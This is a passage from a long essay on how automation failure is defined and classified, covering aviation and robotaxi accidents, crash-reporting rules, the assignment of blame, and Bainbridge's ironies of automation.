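The taxonomy sorts mechanisms rather than whole accidents, so this overlap is not necessarily a defect. But adding up accidents by class would count some of them more than once. The phrase "unexpected or hidden" also combines two problems with different remedies. On flight 1951 the mode was displayed, but the crew also needed to realise that it was wrong for that stage of the flight.

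Air Transat flight 236 is easier to classify. In August 2001, the Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to a landing in the Azores. An automatic system had helped refill the leaking side with fuel from the tail, which delayed the warning of a fuel imbalance between the wings. The transfer system had not malfunctioned, so there was no automation failure in the narrow sense. Skraaning and Jamieson classify it as a systemic failure because an active automatic system masked a failing component.

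Qantas flight 72, another A330, shows that failures can also arise inside the computers. In October 2008, electronics on the aircraft sent some data with the wrong labels, which produced false readings of the angle of attack. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the readings were brief enough to get past the software's checks. They describe the event as a basic error combined with a flaw in the algorithm's design. Even the narrow definition would include at least part of this event.

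Other accidents in the commentaries suggested additions to the taxonomy. The crew of Kenya Airways flight 507 had not engaged an automatic system, so accidental activation and deactivation could be extended to include failure to activate. Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 involved a partial loss of automation, while the original elementary class mainly covered complete losses. On Aeroflot-Nord flight 821, the automation compensated for unusual control conditions until it was disengaged, so automation can evidently camouflage such conditions as well as broken components.

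Emilie Roth, drawing on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, proposed including failures of design foresight. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that their original taxonomy should have included these, and published a revised version that incorporated many of the suggestions. They also admitted that more detailed mechanisms are harder to understand, and that those that mention something specific to one industry, such as weather, may not apply to another.

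### Accidents in which no component fails

An accident can happen even if every component meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point central to her work on safety. In a 2004 paper that Chiou quotes, she wrote that "dysfunctional interactions" between components had received less attention than component failures.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example of a system failing even though its parts behaved as designed. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a landing, shutting down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. The legs were expected to produce such a signal, and the software responded to it as written, but the designers had failed to make the two work together.

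Chiou gives a more everyday example, in which hospital monitors can each sound their alarms correctly but together produce so many that staff stop responding. Making each monitor more reliable would not solve this problem. Adding a spare monitor would not help either, because redundancy mainly protects against a component breaking down.

Leveson's hazard-analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. It has four main steps:

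1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and where the system ends.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. This can include software, operators, managers and regulators.
3. Find commands that would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is given at all in those conditions, because its timing or order is wrong, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
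4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

An autothrottle can safely reduce thrust to idle just above the runway, but not at several hundred feet. An analyst would look for every way the unsafe command could arise, whether or not anything had broken. Possible causes include a false height reading, a badly chosen rule or a pilot's misunderstanding.

STPA also sets a rule that the system should include the parts over which its designers have some control, and that everything else belongs to the environment. An aircraft's manufacturer can control how the aircraft responds to a gust of wind, but not the gust itself. An airline controls its own training and maintenance, but it cannot rewrite the autothrottle's software.

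This gives each organisation a reason for its boundary that does not depend on whom it wants to blame. However, an organisation can still understate how much it controls. A manufacturer might describe pilot training as the airline's business even though the manufacturer writes the manuals. Someone still has to examine the gaps between the organisations' analyses.

Caldwell criticised Skraaning and Jamieson for overlooking an older method, failure modes and effects analysis. Analysts using it list the ways a system could fail and rank them by likelihood, severity and how easily someone would detect them. Ease of detection is particularly hard to estimate, and Caldwell thinks experiments with operators could help. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that better evidence would improve the method, but noted that it is usually applied to one failure at a time, which makes it poorly suited to accidents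 like flight 1951.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Several critics thought the taxonomy was still too narrow. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argues that most automation now belongs to systems with many people and machines, so it is hard to isolate one operator and one automated device. She proposes studying how the whole team responds to a failure. She would also reconsider the taxonomy's separate category for human slips, because misleading design or outdated training can cause them.

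Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and took reconnaissance photographs. In some trials, a display failed to show location information. In others, a supposedly autonomous team member, played by a person working with the experimenters, misunderstood requests or made other errors.

The human participants dealt with the display failure by passing the missing information to each other. With the faulty team member, they either kept repeating their request or moved on without a photograph. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because they believed the artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than they did.

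Cooke concludes that people expected more of autonomy than of automation and therefore responded differently. That may be right, but the two failures also differed in what participants could do about them. They could get missing information from each other, but they could not do the faulty team member's job. A fairer comparison would give participants the same remedy for both failures.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they shared the sociotechnical view but found it hard to reproduce whole organisations in an experiment, even in an advanced simulator. They also feared, reasonably, that a wider concept would include every bad outcome involving automation. Yet they would classify the faulty-team-member experiment as a study of a human misconception, which suggests that experimenters can study at least part of the group Skraaning and Jamieson had excluded.

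Chiou worries about how the labels affect what people investigate. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and its testing, while "human performance challenges" directs it to operators and their training. Neither clearly directs attention to an organisation that knew about a problem and did nothing. She also asks who decides that a design is "overly complex", and whether an operator's unfamiliarity with a machine reflects poor training or an interface that makes the machine hard to learn.

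Chiou suggests replacing the separate columns with labels that can overlap. A training problem could then also be labeled an interaction breakdown, which might bring together the people responsible for training and design. Skraaning and Jamieson said they had never meant to assign blame, and reworded parts of the taxonomy to discourage it. But overlapping labels would be a better solution, since their own classification of flight 1951 already uses two labels.

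Endsley objects that the taxonomy mixes causes and effects. For example, it lists switching off automation by accident as a human slip, but a poor interface can also cause this. She proposes a model that separates initial events from outcomes and places between them the defences that might prevent harm. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that a taxonomy is meant to classify things, not explain their causes, and that accidents in complex systems rarely follow a single line from cause to effect. This is a fair defence of the taxonomy as a catalogue, but designers still need something like Endsley's model to decide where to intervene.

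Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that she sees no evidence that people respond differently to the different classes of failure. In their reply, Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this evidence was missing and said they were studying the effects of systemic failures in nuclear simulators. Until such studies compare the classes, researchers can use the taxonomy to vary their scenarios, but not to predict which scenarios will be hardest for operators.

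Endsley also examined a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. By her count, 61% involved complex logic that did not behave as expected or as the situation required, and only 8% involved erroneous inputs. False sensor readings, which were central to the MAX and Schiphol accidents, may therefore be less typical than those famous cases imply, although these figures do not measure how often each problem occurs in aviation as a whole.

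### The operator's point of view

Van Paassen and colleagues start from what operators need from automation, and count it as failing if it prevents operators from achieving their assigned goals. They also ask whether people still have a real possibility of controlling the outcome. If a broken sensor disables an automatic function, the pilot has lost that function, even though an engineer may say the sensor is not part of the automation.

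Their alternative taxonomy has four classes:

- Basic failures are breakdowns in hardware, data or power.
- Design-induced failures occur when the automation works as built but defeats the purpose of its users or designers.
- Coordination failures occur when people and automation, or several automated systems, work together poorly.
- Systemic failures arise from complex interactions among several automated functions, their surroundings and the operators.

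One example given of the design-induced class is the 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024. When the cabin lost pressure, a device automatically opened the cockpit door, as intended, but the door then struck and blocked a lavatory door. The device's designers had apparently not foreseen where the cockpit door would end up.

The four classes resemble Skraaning and Jamieson's, though the two schemes use "systemic" differently. Skraaning and Jamieson welcomed the comparison and agreed that designers sometimes draw the system boundary too narrowly in order to claim that their automation has not failed. They were less convinced by the theory behind the four classes, which draws an analogy between automation and levels of human skill and reasoning. The analogy fits basic and design-induced failures well, but it does little to separate the other two classes.

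The test of lost function also has limits. A train's automatic braking system may detect a danger and stop the train, which prevents the driver from arriving on time but is what the system is for. Whether this is a failure depends on the goals of the whole system, not only on what the operator wants at that moment.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should focus mainly on specifying how an interface should show what the automation is doing, rather than on the failures themselves. He wants this specified both for when the automation fails and for when it "performs as designed" but still contributes to an accident, because a pilot needs to understand the situation in either case.

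Skraaning and Jamieson consider this too restrictive. If specialists only correct interfaces after accidents, they may miss recurring problems they could have studied beforehand. Studying failures and designing displays are more complementary than the exchange suggests. A designer needs to know how the automation can go wrong to decide what a display should show, and a list of failures is of little use to the pilot if the display hides them.

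### What driving experiments have tested

The choice of definition affects research on automated cars. Many experiments use a take-over scenario, in which an automated car in a simulator stops driving itself and the researchers measure how quickly and how well the person takes control. Kanaan and Donmez, who wrote one of the commentaries, reviewed 164 driving studies for the kinds of failure they included. They placed 93 failure events in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy.

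Skraaning and Jamieson quote these results from the review:

| Class | Number of studies | Percentage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human-automation interaction breakdowns | 82 | 88% |
| Elementary automation failures | 22 | 20% |
| Systemic automation failures | 2 | not given |

The counts add up to more than 93, so some studies probably belong to more than one class. The percentages are also inconsistent, since 82 is 88% of 93 but 22 is about 24%, not 20%. These problems do not affect the most striking result, that only two studies tested a systemic failure.

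The review partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suspected that experiments relied almost entirely on a sudden and unexplained loss of automation. Kanaan and Donmez classified most of the driving studies as involving unexpected or hidden modes. However, the boundary between these classes is not firm. In another commentary, Shannon Roberts associated failures at a driving system's known limits with the elementary class when the car clearly warned the driver. Another reviewer might therefore divide the 82 and 22 studies differently.

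Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for the lack of variety. Researchers may have to guess how a new technology will fail, or may lack the money to build realistic scenarios. Some may not need different failures to answer their question, and others may choose what is convenient. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma are more critical, arguing that most take-over research bears little resemblance to real automated driving and has become a "self-sustaining convenience".

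Loft identifies a related problem in his own experiments. Participants usually see a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, he has seen operators learn the circumstances in which it is likely to fail. An experiment that removes those circumstances may underestimate what experienced operators can do. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, none of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual choice of failures as representative of real work.

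### Which definition to use

Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy is the most useful starting point for experiments. Researchers need to specify an event before the participants arrive, and the broad definition makes this difficult because it depends on what each participant expects. The narrow definition is easier to apply but excludes events such as the stuck relief valve. By naming the mechanism, researchers can include such events and let others repeat the test. Researchers should also report what the operators could see and what they had learned about the automation, since two groups may respond differently to the same mechanism.

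Designers need to start with the function people could lose and the commands that could cause harm. Van Paassen's test and STPA are suited to this because neither requires a component to break. The narrow definition is still useful for checking individual programs and parts.

Investigators need overlapping labels so that they can classify the same accident in several ways. On flight 1951, they can call the altimeter fault a component failure, the autothrottle's response a systemic failure and the crew's confusion an interaction breakdown, without choosing one as the real cause. Stating the system boundary lets others see which people and organisations the investigators considered.

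The broad definition is also useful for deciding what to investigate. An operator's surprise is a good reason to find out what happened, even though it does not prove that the automation failed.

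## How the boundary changes failure rates, incident reports and blame

The choice of system boundary also changes the numbers people use to judge safety. In an invented example, an airline makes 100,000 flights with a new automatic landing system and records three kinds of event, with no overlap between them:

- On 2 flights, the software calculates a wrong command.
- On 20 flights, the software acts correctly on a false sensor reading.
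- On 50 flights, the equipment does the right thing but the crew misread what it is doing.

An analyst who counts only controller failures reports 2 per 100,000 flights. One who counts failures of the automated equipment reports 22, and one who counts failures of the human-machine system reports 72. Extending the boundary to the airline and the manufacturer would mostly add explanations for the 72 failures, such as a misleading manual or a skipped inspection, and might not add any events.

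The boundary also affects how large an improvement looks. If better sensors prevent 10 of the false readings, the failure rate falls by 45% for the automated equipment, by 14% for the human-machine system and not at all for the controller. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 45% reduction even though pilots would have nearly as many problems as before.

### Failure and recovery

Many equipment failures do no harm because somebody notices and takes over. The probability of losing an aircraft through equipment failure therefore has two parts:

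P(loss) = P(equipment failure) × P(no recovery, given that failure)

If equipment fails 22 times in 100,000 flights and crews fail to recover from 1 failure in 100, the expected number of losses is 22 × 0.01, or 0.22, which is one loss in about 450,000 flights. If crews fail to recover from 1 in 5, the same equipment leads to 4.4 expected losses, or one in about 23,000 flights. To make up the difference with better equipment alone, engineers would have to cut the equipment failures from 22 to about 1.

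This formula leaves out losses that begin when a crew misreads working equipment. If each of the 50 misreadings had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a loss, they would add 0.5 expected losses, more than the 0.22 from equipment failures in the better case.

The two parts are also not independent, since the fault that breaks the equipment may also mislead the crew. The formula allows for this because its second part is the chance that the crew will not recover from that particular failure. Analysts go wrong when they measure recovery from one kind of failure and apply the result to another. Suppose that 4 of the 22 failures also corrupt the cockpit displays, and that crews fail to recover from half of those but from only 1 in 100 of the other 18. The expected losses are then 2.0 + 0.18, or 2.18. An analyst who had tested crews only with working displays would have predicted 0.22, about a tenth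 of the true figure.

Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS had this flaw because they left out the alerts that a real sensor failure triggers. In the invented case, the four misleading failures account for over 90% of the expected losses, so engineers would gain far more by finding and fixing them than by fixing any four others.

In principle, a regulator could use real incidents to estimate both parts of the formula, which are how often the equipment fails and how often nobody recovers from the failure. But existing reporting rules tend to require data on only one or the other.

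### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed together, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, can do all the driving, at least in some circumstances.

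A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without this window, a crash could go unreported because the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact and switched the automation off. Failed attempts to engage the system during the window also count.

NHTSA also counts a car as involved in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed to a collision between others, even if nothing touched the car. A media report or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, so the company cannot wait until it has verified the facts.

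The thresholds differ between the two kinds of system:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital for treatment | Report | Report |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report |
| Air bag deployed | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report for this alone | Report |
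| Lesser damage | No report | Report if the car was the only vehicle involved, or struck another vehicle or an object |

The two totals therefore cover different sets of crashes. Comparisons over time have a similar problem because the original order, as NHTSA (2021) described it, also covered tow-aways for Level 2 systems. Reports on those systems could fall after June 2025 even if the cars crashed just as often. Some companies had also reported Level 2 systems as ADS or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records. It now sorts crashes by the system that was engaged, not by the systems the vehicle had.

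NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not the distance each fleet drove, so its data alone cannot give a crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the automation was designed for, and the written narrative. Outsiders would need the last two to judge whether the equipment, its user or its operating limits were at fault.

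Most importantly for the recovery formula, the order leaves out failures that somebody caught in time. It also leaves out harm without a collision. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews by driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Blocking an ambulance can lead to a death, but it doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something or causes a collision.

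### Disengagements and serious incidents

California's Department of Motor Vehicles tried to count the failures that people caught. It required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. Its 2018 definition counts a switch out of autonomous mode as a disengagement when the technology has failed or when safety requires the test driver to take over at once. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a disengagement occurs when safety requires someone to deactivate the technology.

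Disengagement reports therefore come closer to measuring the first part of the formula, while NHTSA's crash reports record cases where both parts went wrong. But disengagements are an uncertain measure of equipment failure. The definition depends on whether safety required the driver to act, and a cautious driver may intervene when the car would have coped. A company could lower its count by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. The reporting requirement also applied to testing, not to commercial services operating under the state's separate deployment permits.

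The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from the outcome. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

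The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so a provider could not avoid it just by showing that the software worked as designed. The word "indirectly" extends it to harm done by a person who relied on the system, such as a doctor who gives the wrong treatment after the system misreads a scan. The third result does not require physical harm, so a recruitment system that discriminates unlawfully could qualify.

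But the definition of a serious incident is narrow on outcomes, because it excludes dangerous errors that a supervisor catches. The reporting duty applies to high-risk systems and falls mainly on the companies that provide them, which may not know how a customer's staff used the output. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under the EU's separate vehicle and aviation laws, so the definition does not fill the gaps in crash reporting for robotaxis.

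### The remote staff behind robotaxis

A robotaxi without a driver may still have a human supervisor, who works in an office and helps when the driving software cannot determine what to do. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these supervisors. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), describes the industry as still reliant on these supervisors in difficult driving situations.

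Waymo disclosed the most about its staffing. It had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo says the assistants advise the car but do not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A US-based team handles collisions and emergency crews.

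Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes the company's letter, which describes direct control as a "final escalation maneuver" after other interventions have failed. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour and says it lets staff promptly move a badly placed car.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) told NHTSA that none of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Tesla called the figure a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that companies have an incentive to hide it because it would show how limited their cars are.

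Waymo's staffing figures do not show how often its cars get help. With about 43 cars for each assistant, the assistants cannot watch every car continuously. But the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reports in *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* that a typical interaction lasts only a few seconds. If each took ten seconds and the assistants never rested, 70 people could handle about 25,000 requests an hour, or about eight per car. The true number could be anywhere from almost none to that limit. The magazine adds that Waymo's cars usually solve the problem before anyone answers, so even the number of requests would overstate how much help they need.

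Remote help does not by itself trigger a report under NHTSA's order. Companies must report crashes, and if an assistant prevents one there is nothing to report. Advice would not normally count as a disengagement in California either, because the car stays in autonomous mode. Four invented events show what the rules miss:

| Event | Reportable under NHTSA's order? | A disengagement under California's test rules? |
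|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi brakes sharply, and the car behind hits it and does $3,000 of damage | Yes | Not for the crash alone |
| A test driver takes over and avoids a pedestrian | No | Yes |
| A driverless car blocks an ambulance without a collision | No | Only if someone has to deactivate the technology |
| A remote assistant suggests a way round a parked lorry, and the car drives it | No | No |

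If a remote employee takes over driving because the driving system failed, and the car hits something after more than 30 seconds with the system switched off, the crash might fall outside NHTSA's window. At 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 134 metres in 30 seconds.

A robotaxi that requests remote help in uncertain situations may be safer than one that proceeds without it, so a high rate of remote help would not prove that a robotaxi was unsafe. But the public cannot tell how much of a robotaxi's safety record comes from the equipment and how much from the people helping it. If a company reduced its remote staff, the record could get worse even with no change to the software. Mondaq reports that NHTSA opened a public docket in July 2026 on new guidance that will include remote assistance. Markey has said he will introduce a bill to force disclosure.

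### Responsibility without authority

After an accident, people also use the system boundary to decide whom to blame. Supervisors are especially exposed to blame because they are formally responsible for the outcome but may have little power over it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) calls this a "responsibility-authority double bind".

Larry Hirschhorn studied a nuclear power plant where managers required staff to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. A technician given a bad procedure had to either break the rule or follow it and risk being held responsible for the poor result. Waiting for permission each time slowed the work badly. Staff quietly worked around the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

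Machines that give advice can create the same bind. In some early expert systems, the operator typed in data and the program returned a diagnosis. The operator was still responsible for the decision, but the program controlled how the problem was solved. Rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice would count as an error in hindsight. So would rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to solve the problem alone.

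Woods and colleagues say that limited but consistent research suggests separating responsibility from authority makes organisations worse at handling surprises. They cite Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation and argued that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority.

US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. But a pilot cannot use that authority to respond to a fault that the instruments don't show or that leaves too little time to act. Before blaming a supervisor for not intervening, an investigator should therefore establish whether the supervisor could have recognised the failure from the information available and had enough time to recover.

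### Moral crumple zones

Blaming someone who had little control may also protect the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, however, the blame placed on the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which misled them. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that were supplying more. Two weeks later, in a front-page headline, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made errors, but managers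 had also ignored repeated trouble with a blocked filter, and designers had given the operators poor displays.

Certification can produce the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot hands over correctly and the crew then loses control, there has been no mechanical failure under the standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. She applies this to Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed probes. Much of the American press concentrated on the pilots, while the official investigators also considered training and the design of the feedback to the crew.

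Manufacturers sometimes take the blame instead of operators. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the machine show the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* called the cause a "computer mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become "crumple zones", who take the blame for a system's failure, when publicity comes immediately after an accident and when they could see that something was wrong.

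She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show how this can happen but not how often. She was also studying public perceptions more than legal liability. She acknowledges that the Flight 447 pilots had enough information to recover from the stall, so they could deserve some of the blame and still have received too much of it.

Bystanders can also become crumple zones. Google's early self-driving cars had few accidents that the company considered its own fault, but human drivers repeatedly rear-ended them. Elish suggests that the cars may have braked or slowed in ways other drivers did not expect. NHTSA's definition of a crash partly guards against shifting blame to those drivers, because it counts the automated car as involved whatever the other driver did wrong.

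### The Tempe crash and the Florida verdict

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a backup driver at the wheel. The software failed to recognise Herzberg correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber's system could not make emergency stops under computer control and relied on the backup driver to brake, but was not designed to alert her.

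The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Within days the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, according to an Associated Press report that Chiou cites, and received three years of supervised probation.

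The NTSB drew a wider boundary than the prosecutors. In its final report in 2019, it named the backup driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its backup drivers. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

A Florida jury considered a similar combination of failures in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on unsuitable roads. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible, and that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

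The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

In both cases a distracted person failed to stop a car whose automation could not handle the situation. The different results do not show that the law's view of automation had changed, because the cases differed in other ways. Vasquez faced criminal charges, while the Florida trial was a civil case, in which a jury can divide fault by percentage. She was also an employee whose job was to watch a prototype, whereas McGee was a private owner using a product on sale. Uber faced some consequences too, reaching a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. The comparison does show that the type of case matters a great deal, since the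 criminal case in Tempe ended with one person's guilt, while the Florida jury also had to consider the product's design.

### Does a wider boundary excuse careless operators?

Critics of the systems view worry that no one will be responsible if investigators keep widening the boundary. An operator can blame the designer, the designer can blame the deadline, and the manager who set the deadline can blame competition. Woods and colleagues take this worry seriously and open their book with a parable in which reformers shift the blame for an accident from an operator to the managers and designers. The reformers have no ready answer when the managers and designers protest that they followed their profession's rules, had budgets to meet and could not have known the consequences.

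The usual response is a "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason helped to develop in the 1990s. EU law on aviation incident reporting adopted a version in 2014. An organisation with a just culture does not punish front-line staff for actions that fit their training and experience, but it does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a comparable person with the same training and information might well have done the same.

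On this test, a backup driver whose attention drifts after hours of uneventful driving has made an ordinary human error, and the company should have planned for it. Streaming a television show is harder to excuse, even for a bored driver. Uber's weak oversight explains why nobody stopped it, but does not make it reasonable. The same standard should apply to managers. If a company knew that its backup drivers were losing attention and did nothing, commercial pressure would not excuse it.

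A wider system boundary need not weaken anyone's responsibility, because explaining an accident and assigning blame are separate tasks. When a court divides damages, the shares must add up to 100%, so a larger share for the company means a smaller one for the driver. But an accident can have several causes, and finding one does not rule out the others. The Tempe crash might have been avoided if the driver had been watching the road, or if the car's automatic braking had been on.

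A just culture is still difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as gross negligence, usually after seeing how badly things turned out. An airline or a robotaxi company also cannot promise its staff that a prosecutor will accept its judgement. This affects failure counts as well as fairness, because supervisors are often the only people who know about a failure they caught in time, and they have little reason to report it if they expect to be blamed.

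## Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the loss of skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to take away a supervisor's ability to rescue a failing machine. Blaming the supervisor for not rescuing it assumes that they still had that ability. The five-page paper reports no new experiment and draws on other people's research. It mainly discusses process plants, where operators control things like temperature and flow. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result that is the opposite of what people would expect.

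### The tasks designers leave behind

Designers may want to automate because they consider operators unreliable and inefficient. Bainbridge's first reply was that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, because the people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish them.

Bainbridge's second point was that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. The designer did not choose them to suit people's abilities, so the operator may get an arbitrary set of tasks with little support for doing them.

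Somebody also has to watch the automatic part and either take over when it goes wrong or call a more experienced colleague. Bainbridge argued that these jobs need skill, attention, and knowledge of the plant's current state, and that people have trouble maintaining any of them when a machine does the work.

### What taking over requires

Bainbridge illustrates skill with the example of an operator moving a process to a new output level. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments, and the output moves quickly and smoothly to the target. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings above and below it. Part of the difference is how well the operator judges the size and timing of each correction, a skill that is especially likely to fade without practice. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore be a novice again.

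A novice also has trouble working out what is wrong. If the plant responds strangely to a correction, the novice may not know whether the plant is faulty or the correction was badly judged. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes a cruise ship accident that closely fits this account. The captain and another senior officer had chosen a navigation system setting that did not match the actual sea conditions, then increased the system's steering limit to silence an alarm. The second mate took over the watch, saw the ship turning too far and switched to manual steering. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. But he did not know about the settings, so missing information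 may have contributed to the accident as much as poor steering did.

Bainbridge called an operator's knowledge of the current state of the process "working storage". It consists of predictions and decisions about what the process will do next, which take time to form. Operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer has to act without it.

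Operators also need long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. They develop it by trying things and seeing the results, and they remember it by using it often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

### Watching a machine that does the job better

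Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a machine that engineers installed because it does the job better, and called this "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. They can only decide whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the judgement even for that.

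That claim is too strong in general, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A pilot cannot recalculate every thrust setting but can see that the airspeed is too low. The claim fits better when acceptable results are hard to recognise. In a batch process, for example, the correct values keep changing, and the operator needs special training or displays to know what they should be at each moment.

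Monitoring can also be unpleasant, since it combines boredom with heavy responsibility. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present, which defied the managers but also kept the operators in practice.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge did not advise against automation. Her advice on takeover depends on how fast a failure develops and how easily the process can stop:

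- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.
- If the process has to keep going but can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then act.
- If there is less time, operators can gain some with responses they have practised thoroughly on a realistic simulator.
- If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.

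Bainbridge recommended alarms and displays that show target values to help operators monitor the system. The most important readings should come from directly wired instruments, so that operators still have them if the computer fails. Automation should also "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control.

Bainbridge warned that too many alarms confuse people, and operators can misinterpret even a justified alarm. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room. According to Strauch, the operators thought they were seeing a harmless break in the flow and twice restarted the pumps. They did not learn that the pipeline had burst for more than 17 hours, and over 800,000 gallons of oil spilled.

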